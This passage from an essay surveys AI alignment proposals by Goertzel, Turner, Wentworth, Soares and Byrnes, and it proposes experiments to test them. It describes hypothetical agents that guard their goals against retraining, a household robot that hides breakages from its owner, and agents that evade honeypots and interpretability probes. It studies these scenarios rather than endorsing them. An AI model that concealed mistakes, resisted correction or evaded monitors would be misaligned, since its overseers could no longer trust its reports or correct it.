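Goertzel argues that the same flexibility would let the system absorb human values. It would learn from all kinds of joint activity with people, not just from their approval, and find subgoals that suit both its top-level goals and the culture around it. He expects its values to resemble its teachers' but be more consistent. For example, it might not value feeding a hungry child nearby far more than feeding one on the other side of the world.

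He would even consider letting the system change its top-level goals, because an advanced mind with goals fixed by a more primitive one might develop a contorted psychology. He compares this to people, who inherited strong drives related to reproduction and status and satisfy them indirectly through, for example, romantic love, birth control and athletic competitions. But the comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. If evolution is the designer and reproduction is the intended goal, birth control lets people satisfy their drives while avoiding that goal, which is the kind of outcome a designer fears.

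One objection is that a system flexible enough to absorb human values could absorb almost any others. The creature in *Black and White* also learned from its player, and could conclude from tactical orders that it should attack villagers. Goertzel's goals of pleasing people provide some protection, since a system that upset its teachers would score badly on those goals. But the system would also judge people's pleasure by an approximation, which it could correct only as far as its current goals led it to. Goertzel admits that it might deviate in complex and unexpected ways. He gives reasons to expect a good outcome, but doesn't describe a mechanism that would prevent drift while still allowing learning.

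### A robot that likes diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner proposes shaping one goal early and letting the agent protect it later. He imagines how designers could train a robot to acquire and make lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and the story counts as a success even though the robot kills everyone. He presents the story as plausible, not as a forecast.

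The robot begins with a network that has already learned about the world, including what diamonds are. It learns to move by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds. A trainer then watches it and presses a "+1" button whenever it approaches a diamond. People have trained physical robots in a similar way. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes sessions in which a trainer used a handheld presentation remote to reward a robot called Nexi.

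To prevent the robot from learning to approach anything shiny, the trainer replaces the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalises the robot for approaching. Turner wants the trainer to do this before the robot understands its training, because a robot that understood could avoid shiny objects merely to stop the trainer from changing its goals.

The trainer then sets harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, and rewards the robot near a diamond at the end of each. Because diamonds are present at every reward, Turner expects the robot's attraction to them to grow more than any other. To teach the robot not to settle for a few diamonds, the trainer also penalises it for taking two guaranteed diamonds and rewards it for choosing a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. Eventually the robot understands how training changes it and takes steps to keep valuing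 diamonds.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Someone who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs, for example, may first give it treats for just lifting its front paws. On this view, the reward only has to produce the right goal while the agent is learning, and it can do that even if a very capable agent could find mistakes in it.

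This depends on early goals lasting. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their early goals, but they were small networks trained in two stages. A comment on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suggests that early training may matter less in larger networks, where each update makes a smaller change, although larger networks also usually train on more data.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the story fails because trainers make mistakes. Occasionally failing to reward the robot for a real diamond would do little harm, but rewarding it for a convincing fake would make "approach things that look like diamonds" fit the rewards better than "approach diamonds". Adding fakes to the penalised objects helps only if the trainer can recognise them. Turner replies that the robot would probably learn several overlapping attractions, and that a few mistakes would only slightly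 weaken the intended one.

They disagree about how quickly a small advantage grows. Suppose the trainer rewards 500 approaches, 490 to real diamonds and 10 to fakes. An attraction to real diamonds explains 490 of those rewards, and an attraction to anything diamond-like explains all 500. If each attraction grows in proportion to the rewards it explains, the second ends up 2% stronger than the first. If each rewarded approach to a fake instead doubles the second's strength relative to the first, ten doublings make it 1,024 times as strong. Wentworth suggested that the growth is exponential, but later said his objection didn't depend on this, since long training could also favour whatever best fits the rewards.

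Evidence from simpler agents gives each of them some support. Moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's levels greatly changed what agents pursued, so a few well-chosen examples can shape a goal, as Turner hopes. But a few misleading ones might also shape it. Luo and colleagues' reward models taught a robot arm to open the wrong drawer, although the mistakes they rewarded were common.

Wentworth also points out that a robot rewarded for approaching diamonds may want to be near them without wanting to make more. He would reward it for increasing the number of diamonds in the world. Turner agrees that the trainer could add this to the tasks, but expects a robot that wants to acquire diamonds to start making them anyway.

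Nate Soares raises a different problem in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). If the robot is trained only to approach diamonds, it never learns to think. If training includes tasks that require thought, the rewards also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answers that his series of tasks does require thought. He also expects the robot to acquire other values, including a desire for power and a weak interest in reward, and considers this acceptable as long as diamonds matter enough to it. So he only needs to keep the side effect that Soares describes small, but he doesn't establish how in his story.

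### Rewarding more than outward behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does. He argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that such rewards will eventually produce agents that seem cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave. For example, a penalty for lying in practice punishes only getting caught, because the reward function can't respond to an undetected lie.

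Suppose the household robot sometimes breaks a cup. It earns 0 for reporting the breakage, 1 for hiding the pieces successfully, and −5 if its owner finds them. If a fraction *e* of its attempts to hide the pieces fail, hiding earns more than reporting when

$$(1-e) - 5e > 0$$

or when *e* is below 1/6, about 17%. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers the threshold to about 2%. The robot would then hide fewer cups, but it would also have more to gain from learning which ones its owner won't find.

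For the same reason, Byrnes expects little from honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that let trainers catch and punish the agent. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail but didn't make him want to stay, so he will leave if a riot opens the gates and kills the guards.

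A sceptic might expect the robot to learn the simpler rule, "don't hide breakages", before any exceptions. Byrnes replies that simplicity matters only when rules fit the rewards equally well, and that agents readily learn exceptions, such as that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue. But the simple rule might last if a clumsy robot were caught every time early on and then stopped trying to hide anything. Byrnes concedes that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that earns the most reward.

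Byrnes's alternative is a reward that also depends on what happens inside the agent. Curiosity rewards already do, although he thinks they make agents harder to align. He is more interested in human social drives. *Reward Function Design* explains how a thought alone could trigger a reward or penalty. A brain may have an innate detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has crawled out of sight. If a learned predictor feeds the reward system, believing that a spider is nearby can trigger the same penalty as seeing one. Similarly, people can feel pride by imagining a friend's approval, even if the friend never finds out what they did.

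A designer could penalise a household robot whenever a probe detects that its network represents a hidden breakage, whether or not the owner finds the pieces. But in his own argument against behaviourist rewards, Byrnes warns that reinforcement learning will find and exploit the errors of any trained classifier that supplies the reward. A probe is also a trained classifier, so the robot might learn to represent breakages in a way that the probe misses.

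The designer also has to find the right concept to detect. In comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that one obstacle to having an agent learn what people want is working out which of its learned concepts, if any, correspond to a human or to human values. Herd and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call representation drift. Another commenter doubts that any single number, however cleverly designed, can remain a safe target for a very capable agent.

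Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and he describes a dilemma much like Herd and colleagues'. If training continues too long, the agent's desires fit the reward so closely that it exploits the reward's mistakes. If training stops too early, its desires depend on the order of its experiences, and it may apply them badly in new situations. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that researchers have neglected such questions, and says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

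### What would each position have to show?

To support their dilemma, Herd and colleagues would need to compare two agents that keep learning in the same world, one with a fixed goal and one whose goals can spread by association. Researchers could teach both agents that one of their concepts was wrong, for example that some "toys" are parts of an unfinished game, then give them choices like those in Brown and Young's mazes. If the dilemma is real, the fixed agent will misapply its goal more often, and the associative agent will pick up more unrelated goals and be more willing to alter its own reward. If one agent did better on all these tests, designers wouldn't face the trade-off, at least in that world.

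Goertzel would have to show that a system's values come to match its teachers' values and remain that way. To test this, researchers could first write down which changes would count as learning and which as drift, then give several copies of the system the same weighted goals and different upbringings. Without that list, he could describe almost any outcome as the system absorbing human values. The copies would also need to improve any wrong approximations, including those that gave them high scores.

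Turner's story depends on the robot still preferring real diamonds after long training on other skills. Researchers could vary the share of fakes that the trainer rewards by mistake, then let the robot choose between a real diamond and a fake that it can tell apart. A gradual weakening of its preference as the share rose would support Turner, while a sudden switch to fakes at a very small share would support Wentworth. Testing the later part of the story, in which the robot understands its training and protects its goal, would require a much more capable agent.

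Byrnes would have to compare two robots that behave equally well when watched, one trained only on its outward behaviour and the other also on its internal activity. The main test would be what each robot does after breaking something when it has good reason to think nobody would ever find out. If only the first robot hid the pieces, researchers would still have to check that the second had not simply learned to evade the probe used in its training. They would need a new probe that had played no part in training.
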